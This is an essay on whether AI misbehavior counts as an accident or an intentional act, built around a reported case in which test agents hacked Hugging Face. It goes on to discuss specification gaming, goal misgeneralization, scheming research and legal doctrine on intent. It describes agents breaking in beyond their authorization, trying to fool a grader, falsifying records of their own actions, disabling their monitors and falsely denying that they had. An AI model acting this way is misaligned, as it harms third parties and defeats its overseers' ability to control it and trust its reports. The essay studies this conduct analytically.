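# Is Goal-Directed Misbehavior by an AI System an Accident or an Intentional Act?

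## The question and a case to test it on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one at OpenAI had told them to. The agents divided up the work and changed course when an approach failed, and some wrote that the break-in was outside their assignment, then went ahead anyway. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the break-in an "accidental cyberattack". Both descriptions are fair, which makes it hard to classify the event as either an accident or an intentional act.

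The attack is a case of goal-directed misbehavior, in which an AI system plans, adapts and sometimes hides what it does, and causes harm that no human wanted. Courts and insurers classify harmful events partly by whether somebody intended them, and punishment, compensation and insurance cover can all depend on that classification. The categories they use were developed for people and companies, when only humans made plans.

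### Models, agents and training by reward

A model here is a program whose behavior comes from a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop. It picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, for days if its budget allows. A developer can run one model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task.

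Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The developer sets a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring behavior more likely. That behavior may differ from what the developer had in mind. OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives an example from the training of the models involved. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a hole in the test setup, reached the original and copied it into its answer. The grader rewarded the answer, and training made similar behavior more likely.

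While it works, a current model also writes text for its own use about what it has tried, what it suspects, and what to do next. Most of the evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face comes from this reasoning trace. The trace can be incomplete or wrong about what drove an action, but a human burglar leaves no comparable record.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. Each agent received a target program and a specified flaw, and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions limited agents to that flaw and stated that any other route would count as failure, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organization that studies what AI systems can do and how they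 misbehave.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another and the internet, with access to an internal service for installing software packages. It had also switched off the filters that keep its public models from doing dangerous hacking work, to measure what the models could do without them.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

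The agents discussed them on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. On July 8 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note there asking for ideas, and other agents answered. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

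Within hours of the first note, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would review the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat that check. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, probed the scoring system, and experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI concluded that these efforts did not improve the agents' scores.

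The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' working login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers through previously unknown flaws. Over the following two days they ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. It found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test on July 20.

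### What they were after

OpenAI's first explanation, in its statement of July 21, was that models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later, METR concluded instead that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Stolen answers were less useful to them because many had already decided that their task had no legitimate solution.

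METR reached this by having AI systems read the reasoning traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive that appeared, so an agent could have several. Seeking information about the scorer or access to it appeared in 97 traces, seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89, a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure in 66, and helping fellow agents in 21. When the AI system had to choose one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 percent and solutions or past attempts for roughly 30 percent.

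METR did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and it warns that the two leading motives overlap, because an agent might want past attempts in order to study the scorer. Often an agent had no clear account of how the break-in would help and was hoping to find something useful. The ranking of motives is therefore fairly uncertain, but it is much safer to say that nearly all of these agents were after something connected with passing the test. None of METR's categories is a wish to damage Hugging Face. Lawyers treat a deliberate act differently from its side effects, and the traces suggest that the agents broke in deliberately and harmed Hugging Face as a side effect.

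### Whether they knew the limits

METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The samples are too small to estimate how often this happened, but they rule out the idea that the agents as a group had simply misread their instructions.

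Sometimes a message from another agent ended the hesitation. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but wrote that it should do no unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the post as permission ("Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!") and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

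Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined. Some agents refused. METR quotes one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes another that saw what was on the board and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Agents taking part in the attack also rejected some tactics. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into granting access. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

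The refusals, though few, are useful evidence. The agents that refused had seen the same board as the agents that joined in, so both groups had the information needed to recognize the limit.

### How far to trust the account

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes through METR, which worked under tight restrictions. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and nearly all the material came from July 7 to July 13. The agreement limited them to seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the research model that had caused most of the damage.

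They did have about 1,300 transcripts, but most were extremely long, and they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report marks them.

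Critics have objected that the inquiry was not independent, because the company could set its scope, redact the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. METR concedes some of this. It writes that its wish not to discourage other companies from letting investigators in affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data after serious incidents. It has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

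These restrictions weaken some findings more than others. The finding that agents recognized the limits is based on quotations from their traces, which METR and OpenAI both published. The ranking of motives is based on an AI system's reading, which was largely unchecked. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of training and safeguards, where OpenAI's conduct is most directly at issue.

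### The AI's standpoint and the company's

Asking whether the attack was an accident raises two questions. The first is whether the agents acted purposefully. The record gives good grounds to say that they did, because they picked a target, worked toward it and adjusted their methods when they met obstacles. The second, which is contested, is whether that kind of purpose amounts to a state of mind in the legal sense.

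OpenAI, by contrast, does not seem to have acted purposefully. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at the company wanted Hugging Face attacked, and OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. But its staff chose to run the test without the filters, and without the monitoring of reasoning traces that, by the company's own later estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. They bear on what OpenAI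 should have expected, but they are not evidence that it wanted the attack.

The legal question is mostly the one about the company, because an AI system is not a legal person. Unlike OpenAI, it cannot stand trial, pay damages or hold an insurance policy. The agents' purposes may still matter, but only if a court treats them as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution.

One event can therefore be both accidental and intentional. When a stranger burns down a warehouse, the arsonist acts intentionally, but the fire is an accident for the owner, who can generally claim on a fire policy. The Hugging Face attack is unusual because OpenAI's own software, rather than a stranger, carried it out during a test that OpenAI had set.

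The law sorts such cases mainly by intent, foreseeability and fortuity. Intent means acting in order to bring about a result or, under many rules, being practically certain that it will follow. The heaviest criminal punishments usually require intent, and it can also open the way to extra damages meant to punish. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. Much of the law of compensation depends on foreseeability, because a company that meant no harm can still owe damages if it should have seen the danger and took too little care. Fortuity means that an insured loss must be a matter of chance from the insured's standpoint, and it helps determine whether the insurer or the company pays.

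A court could find that OpenAI intended no harm but should have foreseen the attack. Even then, the loss might count as fortuitous, since liability insurance exists in large part to cover carelessness.

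## Specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and scheming

Researchers classify AI misbehavior mainly by how it arose. In specification gaming, the designers set a flawed objective that rewards the wrong thing, and the system does what is rewarded. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is sound, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. In scheming, the system strategically deceives or undermines its overseers to pursue a goal they would not approve.

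The categories also differ in what the system represents, meaning what information it holds that can affect its behavior. A system may represent only the result it is heading toward, or it may also represent a rule against what it is doing or the wishes of the people in charge. None of this requires consciousness, but how much of this information the system had is relevant to judging whether an act was intentional.

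### Rewarding the wrong thing

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" to cover the reward, the training environment and anything else that determines what counts as success.

Specification gaming can arise when a designer wants an outcome that is hard to measure and so rewards a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. As long as doing the task properly is the best way to score, training improves both the proxy and the real outcome. But if the system stumbles on a behavior that scores well without doing the task, training strengthens that behavior instead, because training is based only on the score.

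The classic example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

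The boat agent had learned which movements led to points. There is no reason to think it represented a race or had any information about what OpenAI wanted. It also didn't break any rules, since no one had given it any.

Krakovna and colleagues blame such behavior on the task specification, not on the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it is more likely to find an intricate loophole. They also concede that there is no objective way to tell gaming from ingenuity. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also found an unexpected route to its objective when it played a move that astonished human experts, but people were delighted by it. The term "gaming" therefore means that a behavior differs from what the designers wanted, and leaves open whether the system intended anything and, if so, what.

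*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem mathematically. A system's policy, π, is its way of choosing actions. J(π) is the average amount of what the designers really want that the policy achieves, and P(π) is its average score on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which P(π₂) > P(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁), so that switching from the first to the second raises the score and worsens the outcome. If the system can adopt any policy, including policies that choose partly at random, hacking is impossible only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the real aim does, or if either J or P is the same for every policy and therefore useless as guidance.

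The theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful proxies that resist hacking always exist. Still, a developer who trains a flexible system on an imperfect reward cannot rule out gaming in principle.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models more prone to specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to tools took illegitimate shortcuts. The rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, calls this comparison suggestive, which seems right for one family of models on one benchmark. The zero rates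 also suggest that capable models need not exploit every loophole.

### Cheating with the rule in view

The CoastRunners agent didn't process language, so no one could have told it to stay on the course. Current agents read their instructions, which can include prohibitions.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents behave when given such a prohibition. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and directed the agent to abort and explain why if the task was impossible.

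Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when they received that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

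Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. To test it, he showed agents the same cheat under different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82 percent did if it marked the cheat as accepted. Those agents had the rule in their instructions and had just been reminded of it. They resemble employees who know the written policy and have watched managers allow breaches of it.

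Permission can't fully explain the copying, because the rate was still 68 percent after an audit and a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The record also showed agents code that passed when every honest solution failed, and Vaid accepts that this may explain part of the effect. He also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed. The reading was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw an unlabeled one. This difference fits the permission account, but the margins of error overlap.

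Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so it is hard to say that the situation forced the other models to cheat.

Agents that have cheated once also tend to keep cheating, at least for a while. In Vaid's study, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the word game Wordle. Three models played runs of ten games with a solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never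 used it. The repeated cheating looks more like a method the agent keeps using for as long as it remembers it than a series of slips.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and all of his tasks had the same kind of flaw, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. The cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

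### The wrong goal from the right reward

A system can learn an unwanted goal even when its designers reward the right thing throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that "competently pursues an undesired goal" that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, against a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored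 it and ran skillfully to the right-hand end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behavior and the same reward, but "go right" was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough for the system to acquire real skill, and some proxy must track the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, but they are not sufficient, because the goal a system learns also depends on what its design makes easy to learn.

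Variety of the right sort helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues test whether the agent had the wrong goal or was simply broken by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some reward. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the system is a device following a pattern that no one has optimized for anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). A character that clears every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is easier to explain as pursuing a reward than one that gets stuck against a wall, which might as well be a device.

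Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside a bot that visited them in the right order, so it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it, avoiding obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties. The agent could observe the penalties, but it kept following because that had always worked in training.

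The difference between the two failures affects what counts as an accident. Langosco and colleagues write that when a system's skills fail, the only risks are "accidents due to incompetence", whereas a skilled system with a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that improving a system's ability to predict and plan should reduce failures of skill but may worsen failures caused by wrong goals. If an accident means a malfunction, the CoinRun agent's behavior is hard to call an accident, because the agent runs extremely well but to the wrong place.

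Saying that these agents have goals implies little about their minds. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, a system has a goal if one can view its behavior as performing some task well. They say that this does not require an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that the examples up to then conclusively showed goal misgeneralization only in this behavioral sense. The CoinRun agent acted as if the end of the level were its target. It had no rule against running past the coin, and its only information about what its trainers wanted was the rewards they gave.

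### Goals that nobody wrote

A decision about training can settle which goal an agent acquires, though the word "emergent", which people often use for such goals, can suggest that they came from nowhere. No one programmed the agent to go right, but someone put the coin at the right-hand end of every level. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and it kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not. The coin's position and the episode length probably both seemed like details at the time.

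A goal is emergent, then, if no one specified it and it arose from conditions that people chose. How much control those people had varies. Someone who has noticed that the coin is always on the right can easily randomize its position in 2 percent of the levels. But Langosco and colleagues warn that when a complex task has many possible proxies, it may be very hard to predict which goal a system will learn.

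A case from 2026 shows the same thing in a commercial model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence was valuable, and it had disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős two months earlier. During limited use inside the company, it also took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the model had learned not to give up and applied the same persistence to the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use.

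That looks like goal misgeneralization. If continuing always coincided with doing what the user wanted in training, a model could learn to continue regardless. It might equally be specification gaming. If a grader ever rewarded a model for getting around a restriction, the model learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded. OpenAI has described one such reward in the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face, given when an agent copied the software it was supposed to recreate. The two explanations predict much the same behavior, and only the training records can distinguish them. METR's inquiry did not cover training, so the public record doesn't show how far each explanation applies to the Hugging Face attack.

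Goals can also emerge during a run, with no further training. Vaid's agents used released models whose settings did not change, yet a sentence about acceptance and a teammate's code were together enough to change their behavior. On the message board at OpenAI, METR found agents risking failure at their own tasks by joining experiments to gather information for the group. Some already believed they had spoiled their chances, so they may have risked less than it seems. Even so, each agent had its own assignment, and none included helping a collective.

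### Scheming

A system that games a reward or follows a misgeneralized goal may do so openly, as the boat did by circling where anyone could watch. Scheming adds deception, so the system must represent more. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on research at the testing organization Apollo Research, Meinke (2025) lists three requirements. The system must be directed toward a goal. It must have situational awareness, which means information about its own position, such as that it is an AI model and that people are testing or monitoring it. It must also be able to work out that deception would serve the goal.

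Training can supply the goal, information and planning skill that scheming requires. Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization leaves the system with a goal that its overseers do not share. General training on text, along with the instructions and files in front of it, gives it information about how people oversee AI systems. Practice at long tasks makes it good at anticipating obstacles, including overseers who would object. Together, these make concealment another step in a plan. To hide the right things, the system has to represent its overseers' wishes well enough to roughly predict what they would object to.

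Apollo's researchers tested whether models could scheme by prompting them into situations where deception would help them reach a goal. Meinke distinguishes covert subversion, in which a model takes an unwanted action while avoiding detection, from deferred subversion, in which it behaves well for the wrong reasons. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 2024 models from several companies deceived strategically in these tests, in some cases by disabling oversight or slipping subtle errors into their work. The experiments show that these models could scheme when a situation favored it, but they provide much less evidence about how often a model arrives at a conflicting goal unprompted.

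Starace and colleagues go further and argue that no reward signal encouraged the deception, so it must have emerged as a means to other ends. No one set deception as an objective, but graders can reward it without anyone noticing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the raters rewarded it even though they wanted a real grasp. Nobody can rule out something similar in a large commercial model without examining its training.

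Attempts to stop cheating can have the same effect. Vaid recounts an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the reasoning traces of coding agents and detected cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating and wrote traces that concealed it. As with the boat, the likely reason is that the researchers wanted one thing and rewarded another. They wanted agents that didn't cheat, but they rewarded agents that the monitor didn't catch. So concealed cheating can result from specification gaming of the oversight itself, without any plan to deceive.

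### From taking a shortcut to hiding it

The ExploitGym agents went from one kind of behavior to the other within hours. Working out how to compute the flag was a textbook case of specification gaming, because it let them submit the correct answer without carrying out the break-in that the answer was supposed to prove.

The agents held back in case a grader checked how they had got the flag. They began to call one another "poisoned" if the computed flag already appeared in their records, and warned newcomers not to look at it. According to METR, an agent that coordinated much of the work set out to find a general way to make a flag look legitimately captured and a way to erase the evidence that an agent had seen the flag before. METR found falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all small in scale.

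At that point the agents had gone from trying to satisfy the test to trying to control what the grader would believe. Their behavior fits Meinke's requirements well. Their goal was to pass, they had a detailed (though mistaken) picture of how the grading worked, and they concluded that a false record would let them pass. They had information about the rule, and their plans depended on predicting what an overseer would reject.

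The agents' cheating on the test can be called scheming even though their goal was narrow and the check they feared did not exist. They still tried to deceive, and the definition doesn't require a far-reaching goal or a successful deception. OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model now has a term for such borderline cases, "oversight gaming", which applies when a model acts on its reasoning about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored, in a way that would undermine what the test result is supposed to mean. The company measures this kind of reasoning by what models write in their traces, so it would miss a model that games oversight without writing about it.

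Two incidents that OpenAI reported in October 2026 are harder to classify. On October 3, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat system, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed its monitor to match an existing version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

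Both agents knew about the monitoring, since they had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether this was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring, and that it has seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because investigators are most likely to miss misbehavior that is successfully concealed. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

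The first October case looks more like a misreading of an instruction than like scheming, because the agent had a reason, though a poor one, based on something a person had told it. The false denial in the second case is more troubling, but it could still be an error, since an agent can misreport its own work without intending to mislead. Calling it a lie would require showing that the agent still knew about the removal when it answered, and that it gave the false answer to keep the user from finding out.

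## Intent in criminal and tort law, and whether an AI system can have it

Whether an agent's false denial is a lie depends on what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. American criminal lawyers treat knowledge and purpose as separate states of mind, both more culpable than recklessness and negligence. This ranking comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. Many states have borrowed from it. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both the act and the required state of mind, called mens rea ("guilty mind").

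### The ladder of mental states

Under the Model Penal Code, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object. They cause it knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so criminal negligence is more serious than the ordinary carelessness that makes people liable for damages in tort.

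In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not aim at but knew would happen. Lawyers call this oblique intent. The leading case, *R v Woollin* (1998), concerned a man who lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that jurors could find the intent for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the father had realized this. The trial judge had told them that a substantial risk was enough, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

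American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another, also treats people as intending a result if they know it is nearly certain to follow from their actions. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a lawn chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit in it, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that he had not meant to hurt her. The Washington Supreme Court sent the case back because Brian would still have committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The judge then found that he had known this, and Garratt won. Brian needed to foresee only that she would hit the ground, not that she would break her hip.

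The certainty must be about the particular act. A company that runs millions of tasks may be statistically certain that one of them will go wrong, but that kind of certainty raises different problems, mostly for insurers.

### One deletion at every rung

Suppose an AI agent has to move a customer's data to a new server by midnight and destroys the customer's old records in the process. If we treat the agent for now as a human employee, and its reasoning trace as the employee's notes, the mental state the law would assign it depends on why it destroyed the records and what it had noticed.

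| What happened | Model Penal Code | English criminal law | American tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs disk space and deletes the records because they take it up | Purpose | Direct intent | Intent |
| It wipes a faulty disk to clear an error, having noted that the records on it will go too | Knowledge | A jury may find intent | Intent |
| It runs a cleanup script, notes that the script might catch the records, and does not check | Recklessness | Recklessness | Recklessness |
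| It runs the script without considering the records, although the script's instructions warn about them | Negligence, if the lapse is gross | Usually no crime | Negligence |
| It checks carefully, but a mislabeled folder misleads it | None | None | No negligence |

The agent that deletes records to free up space gains nothing from the customer's loss, but it still acts purposely because destroying the records is its means of getting the space. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) points out that someone who kills a relative merely to get an inheritance still kills on purpose. The agent that wipes the faulty disk would have wiped it even if it had been empty, so the loss is a side effect.

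An agent's level of intent can differ between parts of the same event. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorization and taking information from it. It sets a higher maximum sentence for intruders who damage the system intentionally than for those who do so recklessly. A human who noted that Hugging Face was off limits and then broke in would have given prosecutors most of the evidence they needed to prove intentional unauthorized entry. Prosecutors would have much less evidence of intentional damage, since METR found no sign of a wish to harm the company. A human who sincerely took another person's "GO" for permission, as one agent did, might have a defense even to the charge of unauthorized entry.

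### The argument that no intentional wrong occurs

Treating the agent as an employee assumes that it can have intentions, which many lawyers deny. They argue that an intentional wrong requires an intention, so when an AI system causes harm that no human intended, no intentional wrong has occurred, however purposeful the behavior looked.

The first premise is true of the wrongs in the table's top rows, but the law often does not require an intention to harm. Conversion, the tort of taking or destroying someone else's property, requires only an intention to take or destroy the thing, so a person who burns a neighbor's papers in the honest belief that they are his own is still liable. The argument also leaves open whether a court could find that the company had the missing intention, which depends on the rules for imputing intent to firms.

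In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept the second premise, at least for present systems. They worry about the conclusion, because a company might escape liability by giving software a job that would make the company liable if a person did it. They propose two remedies, both familiar from other areas of law. Courts can ascribe an intention to an actor regardless of what the actor had in mind, or they can ignore intentions and measure conduct against an external standard, usually reasonable care.

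Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, for example, they would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product and ask what filtering and testing a careful designer would have done, since it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot acted with malice.

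Ayres and Balkin defend this by asking why courts ever consider a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making threats, the state must show that he had some awareness that others could take his words as threats. Without that requirement, people unsure what counts as a threat might hold back lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply a subjective test to it.

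For the deleted records, their approach reduces most of the table to the question of whether the company took reasonable care. A court could answer that without reading the agent's trace, by asking whether the company needed to give the agent permission to delete anything and whether it required a backup first.

The best reply is that a program never bears the penalty. The people at risk under this scheme are developers and users, who do have liberty to protect and may well drop a useful product for fear of a lawsuit. Negligence law ordinarily has this effect, and it is probably acceptable when the issue is compensation. It is much harder to accept in a prosecution for a serious crime, because executives who were merely careless could be convicted of an offense that the legislature reserved for people who meant it.

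The proposed presumption also goes further than the rule cited for it. That rule, from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, covers consequences that the actor knows are certain or substantially certain. Foreseeable consequences are a far larger group that includes most of the harm people do through carelessness. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. A company on trial for what its AI system did would have a right to a fair trial, even though the system itself has none.

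### Intent as a tool for assigning responsibility

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object to the first premise. They agree that some wrongs require intent but deny that legal intent has ever described what goes on in a person's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, and the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have looked serious to a reasonable person. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing employees' knowledge to them. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, and that judges should therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purposes of the rule they are applying.

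They offer five factors for deciding:

- **Autonomy and initiative.** The wider the gap between what people told the system to do and the strategy it came up with, the stronger the case for intent.
- **Goal persistence.** Conduct that adapts to obstacles and continues toward an objective looks more intentional than an isolated act.
- **Inducement of reliance.** It counts if designers built the system to win trust, for instance by simulating empathy.
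- **Opacity.** If nobody can reconstruct why the system acted, courts may draw inferences against the company that controls it.
- **Deployment context.** The threshold is lower in areas such as finance and health care, or where the users are children.

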